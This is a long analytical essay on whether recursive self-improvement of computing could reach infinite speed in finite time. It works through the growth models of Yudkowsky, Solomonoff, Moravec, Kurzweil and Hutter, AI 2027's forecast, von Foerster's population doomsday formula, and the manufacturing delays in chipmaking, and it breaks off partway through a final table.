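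His afterthoughts, printed with the paper, adjust the estimates in both directions. Hardware equal to a brain might cost three to ten times more than he had said, which by itself would delay the starting point by six to thirteen years. But he now thought he had overestimated the size of machine needed to match the computer scientists, by at least as large a factor. Scientists who communicate well get far more done than the same number working separately, and the parts of one large machine could share all their information. So he expected a machine's scientific output to grow by a much larger factor than its capacity. He offers no measurements for this, and it's quite possible that output would grow more slowly than capacity, because extra researchers can duplicate each other's work or have to wait for one another's results.

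### More machines or faster ones

In Solomonoff's model, the machines that do the research never speed up, and the community grows because each year's money buys more of them than the last year's did. In Yudkowsky's version, the group stays the same size, and its members think faster each time they move to a new computer. In Solomonoff's notation, Yudkowsky in effect keeps the second equation and replaces the first with c = x, so the amount of research done in a year rises directly with the power of the hardware and does not depend on buying more machines.

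This gives Solomonoff a clear advantage, because the hardware trend he relies on is in computing power per dollar, which is what his argument requires. Yudkowsky needs faster minds, which the trend doesn't guarantee. But Solomonoff's approach also requires him to assume that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, even where the work is hard to divide.

The explosion depends on the project continuing to buy machines, because the halving time for prices shortens only when the amount of research grows. If the project stopped buying machines once they had doubled the size of the community, prices would halve every two years instead of every four, but the halving time would then stay at two years, which is ordinary exponential improvement.

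Both arguments assume that each doubling takes a fixed amount of research. For Solomonoff it is four years' work by the human community of computer scientists, and for Yudkowsky it is two subjective years. Solomonoff's second equation predicts that a larger community makes computing get cheaper faster, so Kitchen's point that the number of chip designers had grown greatly without shortening the doubling time is more direct evidence against Solomonoff than against Yudkowsky. Solomonoff himself used a constant four-year halving of cost for a period in which the community had been growing for decades.

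### Whether Yudkowsky knew the paper

No known evidence from 1996 shows that Yudkowsky had read Solomonoff's 1985 paper. His announcement of the essay names no sources, and when he later described its origins, he named Vinge and *Great Mambo Chicken*. The content doesn't suggest borrowing either. His argument has no equations, budget or growing population of machines, and his doubling time was half of Solomonoff's. The 1985 paper would also have given him a ready reply when Hanson asked for a more detailed argument.

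Hanson probably didn't know of Solomonoff's paper, since he called Yudkowsky's passage the nearest thing to a coherent argument. If an economist with a particular interest in the question had missed the paper, a seventeen-year-old could easily have missed it too.

The step is also simple enough that two people could take it independently. Anyone who believes that research improves computers at a steady rate, and that computers will one day do the research, only has to ask what happens to the rate. Yudkowsky very likely reached the infinity on his own, but Solomonoff had published it eleven years earlier and warned against taking it literally.

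## Why endless doublings fit into four years

In Yudkowsky's schedule, every doubling is followed by another, so there is no last one. But the intervals between doublings shrink quickly enough that all of them together take only four years.

### Adding up the intervals

Suppose we set aside four years for the whole process. The first doubling takes two years and leaves two. The second takes one year and leaves one. Every doubling takes half of the remaining time, so after *n* doublings there are 4/2^n years left. That is never zero, but it falls below any positive length of time once *n* is large enough. This is all mathematicians mean when they say that the infinite sum 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … equals 4.

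Since the speed after *n* doublings is 2^n, the researchers reach any target speed before the four-year mark. The schedule doesn't define a speed at the mark itself.

When each interval is half the one before, the total is always twice the first interval, so Yudkowsky got three years in the letter where he assumed a doubling every eighteen months. The total doesn't depend on how powerful the computers are at the start. If human equivalence requires more computing power than estimated, the process begins later but still takes four years.

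### Other ratios

Suppose each doubling takes a fraction *q* of the time the last one took, and the first takes two years. After the first doubling, the rest of the schedule is a copy of the whole schedule with every interval multiplied by *q*. So if the total is a finite number *T*, then T = 2 + qT, which gives

T = 2/(1 − q)

The total is finite whenever *q* is less than 1. Yudkowsky's *q* is one half, because his researchers work twice as fast on a task that stays the same size. If each doubling took 80 per cent more thought than the last, researchers working twice as fast would need 1.8/2, or 0.9, times as long as before. The total would still be finite, but it would be 20 years instead of four.

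Intervals can also shrink forever and still have an infinite total. Suppose the *n*th doubling takes 2/n years, so the intervals run 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on. The third and fourth intervals add up to more than one year. So do the next four, then the next eight, and so on. These groups never run out, so the total eventually passes any number.

| Intervals, in years | Time taken by ten doublings | Time taken by all of them |
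|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, … (q = 1) | 20 years | infinite |
| 2, 1.98, 1.96, … (q = 0.99) | 19.1 years | 200 years |
| 2, 1.8, 1.62, … (q = 0.9) | 13.0 years | 20 years |
| 2, 1, 0.5, … (q = 0.5) | just under 4 years | 4 years |
| 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5, … (2/n) | 5.9 years | infinite |

Hanson had worried that each improvement might take longer than the last. The bottom row shows that the argument for a finite date can fail even if each improvement takes less time than the one before. People living through the doublings might not care whether their schedule ever reaches infinity. After ten years, the 2/n schedule has completed 82 doublings and the schedule with *q* = 0.9 has completed six, even though only the *q* = 0.9 schedule ever reaches infinity.

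### The same series in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, used a series of this kind in one of its forecasting models. In that model, an AI's "time horizon" keeps doubling. The time horizon is the length of the tasks the AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human. In one version, the horizon starts at 15 minutes, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. By the same formula, all the doublings together take 4.5/0.1, or 45 months.

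In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal derived the equation for this curve and calculated the horizon it gives for 2030. The result is a complex number with a negative real part, because the curve reaches infinity by the end of 2029, whatever the starting horizon. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the full simulation's most likely date for a superhuman programmer was still the middle of 2026. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings, but most of them are very short.

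As titotal grants, a formula that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a while. The model also switches to another method once the horizon is long enough. The more serious objection is that nobody had a good reason for the 10 per cent, whereas Yudkowsky's ratio at least follows from his premises. The modellers suggested that going from week-long to year-long tasks might be about half as hard as going from an hour to a week. That is consistent with 10 per cent, since each jump is roughly six doublings and 0.9^6 is about one half, but the estimate of difficulty is a guess.

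The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts some corrections, the main one of which would have moved the project's median date back by about nine months. The project kept the shrinking intervals in its later work. Eli Lifland, one of the response's authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he now gives a 90 per cent probability to some version of them, with a wide spread of ratios of each interval to the one before. The spread includes ratios like 0.99, at which the interval takes 69 doublings to halve, and he says there aren't enough doublings in practice for the effect to build up. He sets the ratio mostly from his own sense of how hard the steps are, with some weight on past data, and counts the difficulty of choosing it among the method's biggest limitations.

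Lifland also now measures the intervals by how much the computing used to train an AI has to grow, after adjusting for better algorithms, instead of in calendar time. The sum of the intervals is then a finite amount of growth in adjusted computing, and it gives a date only if adjusted computing keeps growing.

He told AXRP that he expects an infinite time horizon because an AI that beats the best humans at tasks of every length has one by definition. A machine of finite speed and size could have such a horizon. Infinite computing speed is a much stronger requirement, since each step of a calculation would have to take no time.

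### Four years or 2.9

In the essay's schedule, the researchers work at human speed for two whole years and then jump to twice that speed, with no benefit from a partly finished doubling. Yudkowsky doesn't mention this assumption, but the four-year figure depends on it.

Suppose instead that every small improvement reaches the researchers at once. Let *S* be their speed, with human speed as 1, and let *t* be outside time in years. A quantity that doubles every two years grows at a rate of (ln 2)/2, or about 35 per cent a year. Researchers working at speed *S* do *S* times as much research in a year, so the growth rate is (ln 2/2) × S. Multiplying by the current speed gives

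dS/dt = (ln 2/2) S²

Dividing by S² and integrating from S = 1 gives 1 − 1/S = (ln 2/2)t, so

S = 1/(1 − (ln 2/2)t)

The denominator reaches zero at t = 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 years. The first doubling now takes about 17 months instead of 24, because the researchers speed up during it. Each later doubling still takes half as long as the one before.

The researchers reach infinity sooner if they upgrade more often. If they change computers after every subjective year, when chips are about 41 per cent faster, it takes 3.4 years. If they wait until chips are four times as fast, it takes 5.3 years.

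A smooth curve, S = 4/(4 − t), passes through every point of the essay's schedule. It gives 2 at year two, 4 at year three and 8 at year three and a half. After *n* doublings, 4/2^n years remain, and dividing 4 by that gives 2^n.

| Outside time | Essay's schedule | S = 4/(4 − t) | Continuous benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 1 | 1.33 | 1.53 |
| 2 years | 2 | 2 | 3.26 |
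| 2.5 years | 2 | 2.67 | 7.49 |
| 2.8 years | 2 | 3.33 | 34 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 | already past infinity |
| 3.5 years | 8 | 8 | already past infinity |

The formula S = 4/(4 − t) follows a different law from the essay's argument in continuous form. It satisfies dS/dt = S²/4, which means that researchers at human speed improve computers at a continuous rate of 25 per cent a year instead of 35. At that rate a doubling takes them 2.8 years instead of two.

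The curve meets the schedule at their shared points and is above it everywhere between them. After one year, researchers on the curve are working at 1.33 times human speed, while those on the schedule are still working at human speed. Researchers on the curve therefore do more thinking for the same doublings, with each doubling taking 4 ln 2, or about 2.8, subjective years. Anyone who keeps Yudkowsky's figure of two subjective years per doubling has to accept either the steps or the earlier date.

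### The researchers' clock

During a short outside time dt, researchers working at speed *S* experience S × dt of subjective time. Write τ for subjective time, so that dτ = S dt. Dividing the growth equation above by *S* then gives

dS/dτ = (ln 2/2) S

This is ordinary exponential growth, so Finney's point holds for the continuous version too. The researchers live through infinitely many years without seeing progress speed up.

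Almost all of those years come at the end. On the essay's schedule, the researchers complete their hundredth year about a tenth of a microsecond before the four-year mark. If the process stopped a microsecond early, they would have had less than a century to think, although their computers would be about a hundred trillion times faster than at the start.

This makes Yudkowsky's claim that recursive Moore's law can finish any task less impressive than it sounds. The claim is true of the infinite series. But if a problem needs a thousand subjective years of thought and the researchers can't split it among themselves, they finish it 4/2^500 years before the four-year limit, which is less than 10^-140 seconds. If the process stopped any earlier, the problem would remain unsolved.

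### Hutter on who would notice

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, examines what such an explosion would look like to the people involved. He quotes the essay's doubling passage as a succinct version of what he calls "Solomonoff's law", and regards it as the most compelling argument for a singularity. He adds that if the argument is valid, Moore's law predicts its own breakdown, since progress would suddenly become much faster than the law allows.

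He imagines a society of software minds ("insiders") living in a simulated world, while humans ("outsiders") stay at ordinary speed. If the extra computing power speeds up the insiders and their surroundings equally, they can notice the change only if they can see the real world, which would appear to slow down. If their speed grows hyperbolically, "the subjectively infinite future of the virtuals would fit into finite real time", and they would see the outside universe slow towards a halt. He compares this to falling into a black hole, with the roles reversed. The falling astronaut reaches the centre in a finite time by his own clock, while a distant observer waits forever to see him disappear.

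What outsiders see depends on where the computing power comes from. If a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, the outsiders can record the insiders and study them in slow motion for a while, but they fall further behind until their equipment can't keep up. Even a complete recording might be useless, because perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. If the computers instead spread by using more and more matter, the outsiders have to compete for it, and Hutter expects them to lose.

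If the extra computing power runs more insiders instead of faster ones, their society might invent more per year, but Hutter doubts that adding members reliably makes a group more intelligent. More demanding software could also use up the extra power. In November 1996 Eugene Leitl, replying to Yudkowsky on the Extropians' list, complained that his home computer from two generations earlier had started in about a second, ready for programming, while his current one had to load a collection of tools before he could begin on his problem.

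Hutter concludes that a speed explosion needn't be an intelligence explosion. In the extreme case, insiders experience nothing unusual and outsiders see only noise. He asks in what sense this would be an explosion.

Hutter is right that speed and intelligence are different, but whether anyone perceives an explosion seems a poor test of whether it matters. In Kuipers's example, nobody is watching over the weekend, but on Monday there are still thousands of subjective years of work to deal with. Unlike the insiders who notice nothing, Yudkowsky's researchers speed up while the factories and laboratories outside do not, so they would notice that every experiment seemed to take longer. Hutter also considers a mind that speeds up relative to its surroundings. It can reflect more on each observation but gets fewer observations per hour of thought, and he suspects there may be a limit to how much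 it can do with them.

There may also be a limit to intelligence itself. On one measure that Hutter helped devise, scores run from 0 to 1, and no possible mind does better than a theoretical one called AIXI, which would need infinite computing power. He uses chess to show how a change of scale can make progress toward such a limit look like an explosion. Suppose perfect play scores 1 and the best program at time *t* scores *t*, so programs approach perfection at a steady pace. If we instead measure chess intelligence by 1/(1 − *I*), where *I* is the original score, the new score goes to infinity at time 1, though the programs play the same moves.

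Chess ratings show that growing speed can have undramatic effects. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy plots the strength of chess programs from the 1980s onwards. On the usual scale, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of games, strength rose in nearly a straight line while computing power grew exponentially. If each doubling of speed is worth 50 points, a program on Yudkowsky's schedule would have gained 1,000 points by two minutes before the end of the four years. That is a large gain but hardly an incomprehensible one, and the rest of the program's infinite improvement would have to come in those last two minutes.

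### Zeno's runner and machines that take infinitely many steps

The Greek philosopher Zeno of Elea argued in the fifth century BC that a runner can never finish a course, because the runner must first cover half of it, then half of what remains, and so on without end. On a four-kilometre course the stretches are 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4 kilometres and so on, the same numbers as in Yudkowsky's schedule. The usual reply is that infinitely many stretches can add up to a finite distance, and a runner at a steady pace covers them in a finite time.

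The reply works well for the runner because dividing the course into stretches is only a way of describing the run. The runner doesn't have to do anything extra at the end of each stretch, and we already know that people finish races. In Yudkowsky's case, somebody has to design, make and install a new generation of chips by the end of every interval, and we have no independent evidence that such a process can be completed. The sum shows only that time is no obstacle if each generation is finished on schedule.

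A Zeno machine, as computer scientists call it, is an idealised computer that takes half a second over its first step, a quarter of a second over its second, an eighth over its third and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps within one second. Hermann Weyl discussed the idea in 1927. A computer that kept to Yudkowsky's schedule would be a Zeno machine, except that it would carry out a very large fixed number of steps in each interval instead of one.

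Such a machine seems able to answer questions that no ordinary computer can settle by running through cases. Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose one of the researchers checks the even numbers in order. The researcher reaches every number before the four-year mark, and so finds any counterexample in time. If there is none, the researcher is still checking at every moment before the mark. To learn the answer in that case, someone would have to look at the machine at the mark itself. But the schedule only specifies what the machine does before the mark, and that doesn't determine what state it is in at the mark.

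The same gap lies between the ellipsis in Yudkowsky's essay and the word "Singularity" that follows it. Each doubling in the list produces a chip with a finite speed, and a faster chip replaces it before the four years are up.

Hutter thinks physics will probably rule out a strict singularity, but computers are still so far from their physical limits that approaching them might be a reasonable approximation to one. But the researchers would have to keep to the doubling schedule until then, and it becomes very hard to meet while their speeds are still modest. For the tenth doubling, from 512 to 1,024 times human speed, they would have 1.4 days to design the new chips, manufacture them and move onto them.

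## Which growth laws reach infinity and which do not

In the continuous form of Yudkowsky's argument, speed grows at a rate proportional to its square only because each doubling takes exactly two subjective years. Real research could easily follow a slightly different law, so it matters whether such a law would still reach infinity.

Hans Moravec looked into this question in two short notes from 1999 and 2003. He was trying to put Vinge's Singularity into equations and didn't mention Yudkowsky.

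### Moravec's first equations

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, used two quantities: W for "world knowledge", and V for the speed and memory of computers. He assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer power by some factor, and he chose units that make the constants disappear:

V = exp(W)

Here exp(W) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power W. He supposed that in the old days a constant number of people worked at a steady pace without help from computers, so dW/dt = 1. Then W = t and V = exp(t), which is Moore's law.

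Now suppose computers do all the research, and knowledge grows in proportion to their speed:

dW/dt = V

Replacing V with exp(W) and moving everything that contains W to one side gives dW/exp(W) = dt. Integrating both sides gives −exp(−W) = t, if we set the clock so that the constant of integration is zero. Since V is exp(W), this means

V = −1/t

Time t is negative and increases to zero. V is 1 at t = −1, 2 at t = −1/2 and 4 at t = −1/4, and the formula gives infinity at t = 0.

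This is the essay's growth law in different notation. By the chain rule, dV/dt = exp(W) × dW/dt, and both factors equal V, so dV/dt = V². In the essay, the researchers' speed S follows dS/dt = (ln 2/2)S², which is the same equation if time is measured in units of 2/ln 2 years. V goes from 1 to infinity in one such unit, or about 2.9 years, as in Yudkowsky's continuous version. The assumptions also match, because V = exp(W) means that every doubling of speed requires the same amount of new knowledge, and dW/dt = V means that researchers on faster computers learn proportionally faster.

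Moravec thought the most realistic case was that people keep working at a steady pace while computers gradually overtake them. Then dW/dt = 1 + V, which gives V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1). V still reaches infinity at t = 0, without the assumption that machines take over on a particular day. If people alone would double computer speed every two years, the machines' contribution equals theirs exactly two years before t = 0.

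This would be hard to see coming. Ten years before the mixed curve reaches infinity, computers on it are only about 3 per cent faster than Moore's law predicts. Four years before, they are a third faster, and one year before, 3.4 times as fast.

### Whether discoveries multiply or add

Moravec called V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic". He had based it on discoveries that don't interfere with one another. A better sorting algorithm might halve a program's work, a simpler processor design might get twice the computing out of the same number of switches, and a new kind of circuit might fit twice as many switches into the same space. Together these would make computers eight times as powerful. But a lot of new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete or reduces its effect, and searching through a growing body of knowledge may take more and more computation.

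So he tried weaker versions. With V = exp(√W), or even V = exp(W^(1/4)), speed still reaches infinity when computers do the research. Starting from V = 1, this takes 2 of his time units for the first formula and 24 for the second, instead of one. He got ordinary exponential growth only when he weakened the relation to V = W.

He had expected growth to stay finite for a wide range of laws just above V = W, and was surprised that V = W² already reaches infinity in finite time. He explained the square by supposing that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, so their total power grows as knowledge squared. Adding a constant human contribution gives W = tan(t), which reaches infinity at t = π/2.

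We can't tell from the record of chip speeds alone which relation between V and W is right. If a fixed number of people add to knowledge steadily, V = exp(W) produces Moore's law, while V = W produces only the same absolute gain each year. But if research effort has been growing exponentially, V = W produces Moore's law as well. Both relations would then fit the past record, but they would have different implications for whether V reaches infinity once machines do the research. To tell them apart, we'd need to know how much research went into each doubling, which is why Kitchen's point about the growing number of chip designers matters so much.

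### Kurzweil's alternative

Moravec discussed the equations with Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who preferred V = W. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, sets out the model with its constants:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these make knowledge grow exponentially at the rate c₁c₂. Kurzweil made V proportional to W because he thought useful technology accumulates bit by bit, as the brain's many separate modules did during evolution. He admitted that the assumption was conservative, because innovations generally multiply one another's effects, and he gave examples much like Moravec's.

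Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010) quotes a discussion between Kurzweil, Moravec and Vinge. In it, Kurzweil said it was "difficult to justify on theoretical grounds" that knowledge should grow at a rate proportional to a power of itself greater than one. Moravec had offered a reason for multiplying but agreed that it was too simple. Neither had measurements of how much a given increase in knowledge improves computers.

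Kurzweil didn't think growth was merely exponential, though. By his figures, computer power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2005. He explained this by adding the resources that people devote to computing, N, which he assumed also grow exponentially:

dW/dt = c₂NV, where N = c₃ exp(c₄t)

The percentage growth rate of knowledge now rises exponentially, so knowledge grows as a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent is also an exponential. Its doubling time keeps shrinking, but knowledge remains finite at every date.

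Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked why N should grow independently of technology, since better technology presumably makes the economy richer and so pays for more computing. He thought any such feedback would bring the infinity back. That is slightly too strong. The infinity would return if resources grew in proportion to even a small power of knowledge, but if they grew only with its logarithm, the result would still be a double exponential.

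Kurzweil also derived a double exponential from the value of networks. He argued that doubling the size of the internet makes it more valuable to each user, but less than twice as valuable, so he assumed that the value per user grows with the logarithm of the number of users. Applied to knowledge, W, this gives a growth rate of W + W log W. He rejected anything faster because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy.

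Finite resources are a poor reason to prefer the double exponential to a law that reaches infinity, because the double exponential also passes every finite limit. If computer speed followed the W + W log W law, starting at human speed and growing at first at the pace of Moore's law, it would pass 10^100 times human speed within sixteen years, which finite resources rule out as firmly as infinite speed.

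### Just above the exponential

Moravec's first note left the region between V = W and V = W² unexplored. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, dealt with it by combining speed and knowledge into one quantity *x*, which starts at 1, and writing an exponent slightly above 1 as (n + 1)/n:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), which gives x = (n/(n − t))^n

The solution becomes infinite at *t* = *n*. When *n* is 1, the exponent is 2, which is the essay's law. When *n* is 10, the exponent is 1.1 and the solution takes ten times as long to become infinite. As *n* increases, this time gets later and the curve gets closer to an ordinary exponential, but the solution still becomes infinite in a finite time for any exponent above 1.

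Next he tried a growth rate that rises more slowly than any power of *x* above the first:

dx/dt = x(1 + log x), which gives x = exp(exp(t) − 1)

This is Kurzweil's network law, and it never reaches infinity. Squaring the factor in brackets changes the solution to exp(t/(1 − t)), which is infinite at t = 1.

In the table, all these laws start at *x* = 1 with a growth rate of about 35 per cent a year, which corresponds to doubling every two years.

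| Growth rate dx/dt | Size after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Reaches infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2.0 | 5.7 | 32 | never |
| x^1.01 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 34 | 289 years |
| x^1.1 | 2.1 | 6.7 | 70 | 29 years |
| x^1.5 | 2.3 | 56 | past infinity | 5.8 years |
| x² | 3.3 | past infinity | past infinity | 2.9 years |
| x(1 + log x) | 2.7 | 105 | 3 × 10^13 | never |
| x(1 + log x)² | 9.6 | past infinity | past infinity | 2.9 years |

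As with the 2/n schedule, a law that never reaches infinity can be far ahead of one that does. Growth at x^1.1 overtakes growth at x(1 + log x) only when it is less than 10^-900 years from reaching infinity.

Yudkowsky's law can still reach infinity in finite time if his premise isn't exactly right, though the time would no longer be four years. If each doubling takes *r* times as much thought as the one before, the exponent in his law becomes 2 − log₂ r, which stays above 1 as long as *r* is less than 2. Measurements can help show whether *r* stays below 2 in chip research.

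### A test for any growth law

Moravec solved his equations with a computer algebra program, but nobody has to solve an equation to find out whether it reaches infinity. Suppose *x* grows at a rate f(x), which is always positive. Growing by a small amount dx takes a time dx/f(x), so the total time from 1 to infinity is

T = ∫ dx/f(x), from x = 1 to infinity

*x* reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when this integral is finite, meaning that the times spent at larger and larger sizes add up to a finite total, as the intervals in Yudkowsky's schedule add up to four years.

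For f(x) = x^a, the integral is 1/(a − 1) if *a* is greater than 1. If *a* equals 1, the time to reach size *x* is log x, which increases without limit. For f(x) = x(1 + log x)^p, the substitution u = 1 + log x, with du = dx/x, turns the integral into ∫ du/u^p, which has the same form as the first. It is finite when *p* is greater than 1, which is why squaring the log factor made the integral finite.

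Moravec found that multiplying the growth rate x(1 + log x) by 1 + log(1 + log x) gives a triple exponential, which still never reaches infinity in finite time. He added another nested log, saw the same pattern, and wondered what the product would approach if he continued forever. The product is infinite for every *x* above 1, because the extra factors approach 1 too slowly for it to converge. Given any growth law that never reaches infinity in finite time, we can construct a faster one that doesn't either.

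The test depends only on how the law behaves at enormous values of *x*. Growing from 1 to a million takes a finite time under all of these laws, so this stretch can't make the total time infinite. If speed grew at a rate proportional to *x*² up to a million times human speed and proportional to *x* from there on, it would never become infinite. If the order were reversed, it would. Measurements made before computers reach that speed therefore couldn't settle whether speed will become infinite.

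### What people conclude from the infinity

Sandberg compared models of this kind using a general equation, X′ = gX^φ, where X is knowledge and *g* is a constant. If φ is greater than 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential. If φ is less than 1, growth is slower than exponential, and running the equation backwards gives a date in the past when knowledge was zero.

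Moravec's power laws fit this equation directly, and Solomonoff's equations behave like the case φ = 2 once the research community he models is large. Kurzweil's network law gives growth faster than φ = 1 but eventually slower than any larger φ.

Sandberg describes how two economists, Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, used the equation to argue for exponential growth. They required that knowledge never become infinite in finite time and that it never have been zero at a finite date in the past. Only φ = 1 meets both conditions. Sandberg objects that a simplified model of a complicated process needn't hold for all time, and titotal later granted much the same about the curve in *AI 2027*.

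So reaching infinity isn't enough to discredit a growth law, but the infinity isn't much of a prediction either. Sandberg lists nine meanings of "technological singularity", and infinite progress in finite time is the one that few people, if any, consider plausible. He also found it unsurprising that so many models produce explosive growth, since almost any increasing return is enough to produce it. It is harder to tell whether a model that matches reality would also grow explosively.

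### The population that should have become infinite in 2026

World population gave people a chance to watch a formula of this kind approach its date. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published a growth law for the human population in *Science*. Animals in a crowded space compete, which slows their growth. Humans can communicate and cooperate, so the three reasoned that a larger human population might grow by a higher percentage each year. They fitted the idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958:

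N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here *t* is the calendar year. The curve differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent on average. Its growth rate is proportional to N^2.01, almost exactly the square in Yudkowsky's argument, and the curve reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper gave a margin of 5.5 years either way.

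Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) lists the dates when population actually passed several round numbers. The formula's values below are for the start of each year.

| Date | Actual population | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| around 1800 | 1 billion | 0.8 billion |
| 1927 | 2 billion | 1.9 billion |
| 1974 | 4 billion | 3.5 billion |
| 1987 | 5 billion | 4.7 billion |
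| 2022 | 8 billion | 37 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | about 8.3 billion | infinity |

The formula looked good for more than thirty years after publication. The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner redid the calculation with an exact square and the 1972 population of 3.73 billion, and got 2026 again. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that there were still more people than the formula predicted in 1994, the halfway point. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to decline around 1993.

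Sandberg dates the failure to 1970. The two dates probably differ because the fit can be judged in different ways. The law describes the growth rate, which by Cohen's account peaked in the early 1960s. Between 1974 and 1987 the population grew by about 1.7 per cent a year, while the formula's growth averaged 2.2 per cent. But the population started out somewhat above the curve, so the curve did not catch up until the 1990s. Anyone who checked only the total would have thought the law still worked for two decades after the growth rate had stopped matching it.

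The formula implies a doubling time of roughly half the time remaining. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, puts it at five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) recounts that demographers objected that a population can't double in less than the nine months it takes a baby to develop. That limit would have stopped the growth the formula describes, but only about eighteen months before the predicted end.

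Instead it failed about thirty years earlier, because people chose to have fewer children. The economic demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that the population boom had come mainly from falling death rates, which can fall only so far, and that families tend to have fewer children once most children survive. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster's paper was tongue-in-cheek and that he expected social, biological or ecological limits to keep the population in check.

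Two thousand years of data weren't enough to determine which law population would follow next. The 5.5-year margin covers errors in fitting the formula, but not the possibility that the formula is wrong. Even within the same family of curves, a looser fit allows very different dates. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers adjust the constants, suggests moving the infinity to about 2100 and raising the exponent from 0.99 to 1.17, which also gives a reasonable fit by eye. The curve that population has actually followed also agrees with every count made before 1960, and it doesn't go to infinity.

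## Whether faster thinking makes chips arrive sooner

The population formula failed because it left out people's decisions about how many children to have, and Yudkowsky's formula has a similar gap because it leaves out the time it takes to make things. In his schedule, researchers who think a thousand times as fast get their new chips a thousand times as soon. Whether that could be right depends on the steps needed to turn an idea for a faster chip into a finished one.

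### From a design to a working chip

Engineers first decide what the chip should do, work out the logic, place billions of transistors and check the design in simulation. A specialist workshop then makes the masks, which are patterned plates used to print the circuit with light onto a silicon disc called a wafer. The factory builds the chip on the wafer layer by layer. For each layer, it deposits a film, prints a pattern, etches away the unwanted parts and cleans the surface, so an advanced wafer goes through a thousand steps or more. Another plant then cuts up the wafer, packages the chips and tests them. If the tests reveal a mistake, the engineers correct the design and usually have to order new masks and start new wafers.

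A new generation of chips often needs a new manufacturing process as well. Engineers develop one by running trial wafers and measuring what went wrong. The process may require new machines, which may need a new building. The figures below are rough estimates for the most advanced chips of the 2020s.

| Stage | Time | Cost | What a faster thinker could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and simulation | 1 to 3 years | hundreds of millions of dollars | nearly all of it, if the simulations keep up |
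| Masks | weeks | ten million dollars or more a set | very little |
| Wafer processing | 3 to 5 months | around 20,000 dollars a wafer | some of the queueing |
| Packaging and testing | 1 to 2 months | a small part of the total | the choice of tests |
| New manufacturing process | several years | billions of dollars | the analysis, but not the trial wafers |
| New printing machines | a year or more from order to use | 200 million dollars or more each | their design, but not their construction |
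| New factory | 2 to 5 years | 20 billion dollars or more | the planning |

Companies overlap these stages and work on several generations at once, so a new generation can come out every two years even though each takes much longer than that. But even a perfect design, made with an existing process in an existing factory, needs at least four or five months to become a tested chip, which is about a fifth of two years. Wafers spend much of their time in the factory waiting for machines, and better scheduling or spare machines could reduce that wait, but the layers would still have to be added in order.

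In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky suggested a quick way to tell which fields faster minds would help. If a laboratory closes overnight so that its researchers can sleep, their thinking must be what limits its progress. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute of their apparatus, so doubling the speed of all the astronomers would not give them any more telescope time. He concluded that most research is limited by thinking, because most laboratories close at night. Chip factories run overnight because their machines are too expensive to leave idle, so by his test much of chip-making is more like astronomy.

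### When a tenth of the time is waiting

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the relevant point about computers in 1967. If you speed up only part of a job, the rest takes as long as before and soon accounts for most of the time. When a fraction *p* of the job goes *S* times as fast, the whole job takes

(1 − p) + p/S

of its original time. However large *S* gets, this never falls below 1 − p.

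Suppose that 90 per cent of a two-year doubling is thinking and the other 10 per cent is waiting that faster thinking can't shorten. The first doubling takes 1.8 years of thinking and 0.2 years of waiting. For the second, the researchers think twice as fast, so it takes 0.9 years plus the same 0.2, or 1.1 years. The next two take 0.65 and 0.425 years. The intervals keep shrinking but never fall below 0.2 years, or 73 days.

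Altogether, *n* doublings take

0.2n + 3.6(1 − 1/2^n) years

The thinking time adds up to at most 3.6 years, for the same reason that Yudkowsky's whole schedule adds up to four years. Waiting adds another 0.2 years for every doubling, so the total time grows without limit and speed is finite at every date. Growth eventually becomes exponential, with a doubling time of just over 73 days instead of two years.

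With any fixed wait per doubling, even one second, infinitely many doublings would take forever. But the length of the wait greatly affects what happens in the meantime. In the table, the first doubling always takes two years in total, and speed is relative to a human researcher.

| Wait in each doubling | Time taken by ten doublings | Speed ten years after human equivalence |
|---|---|---|
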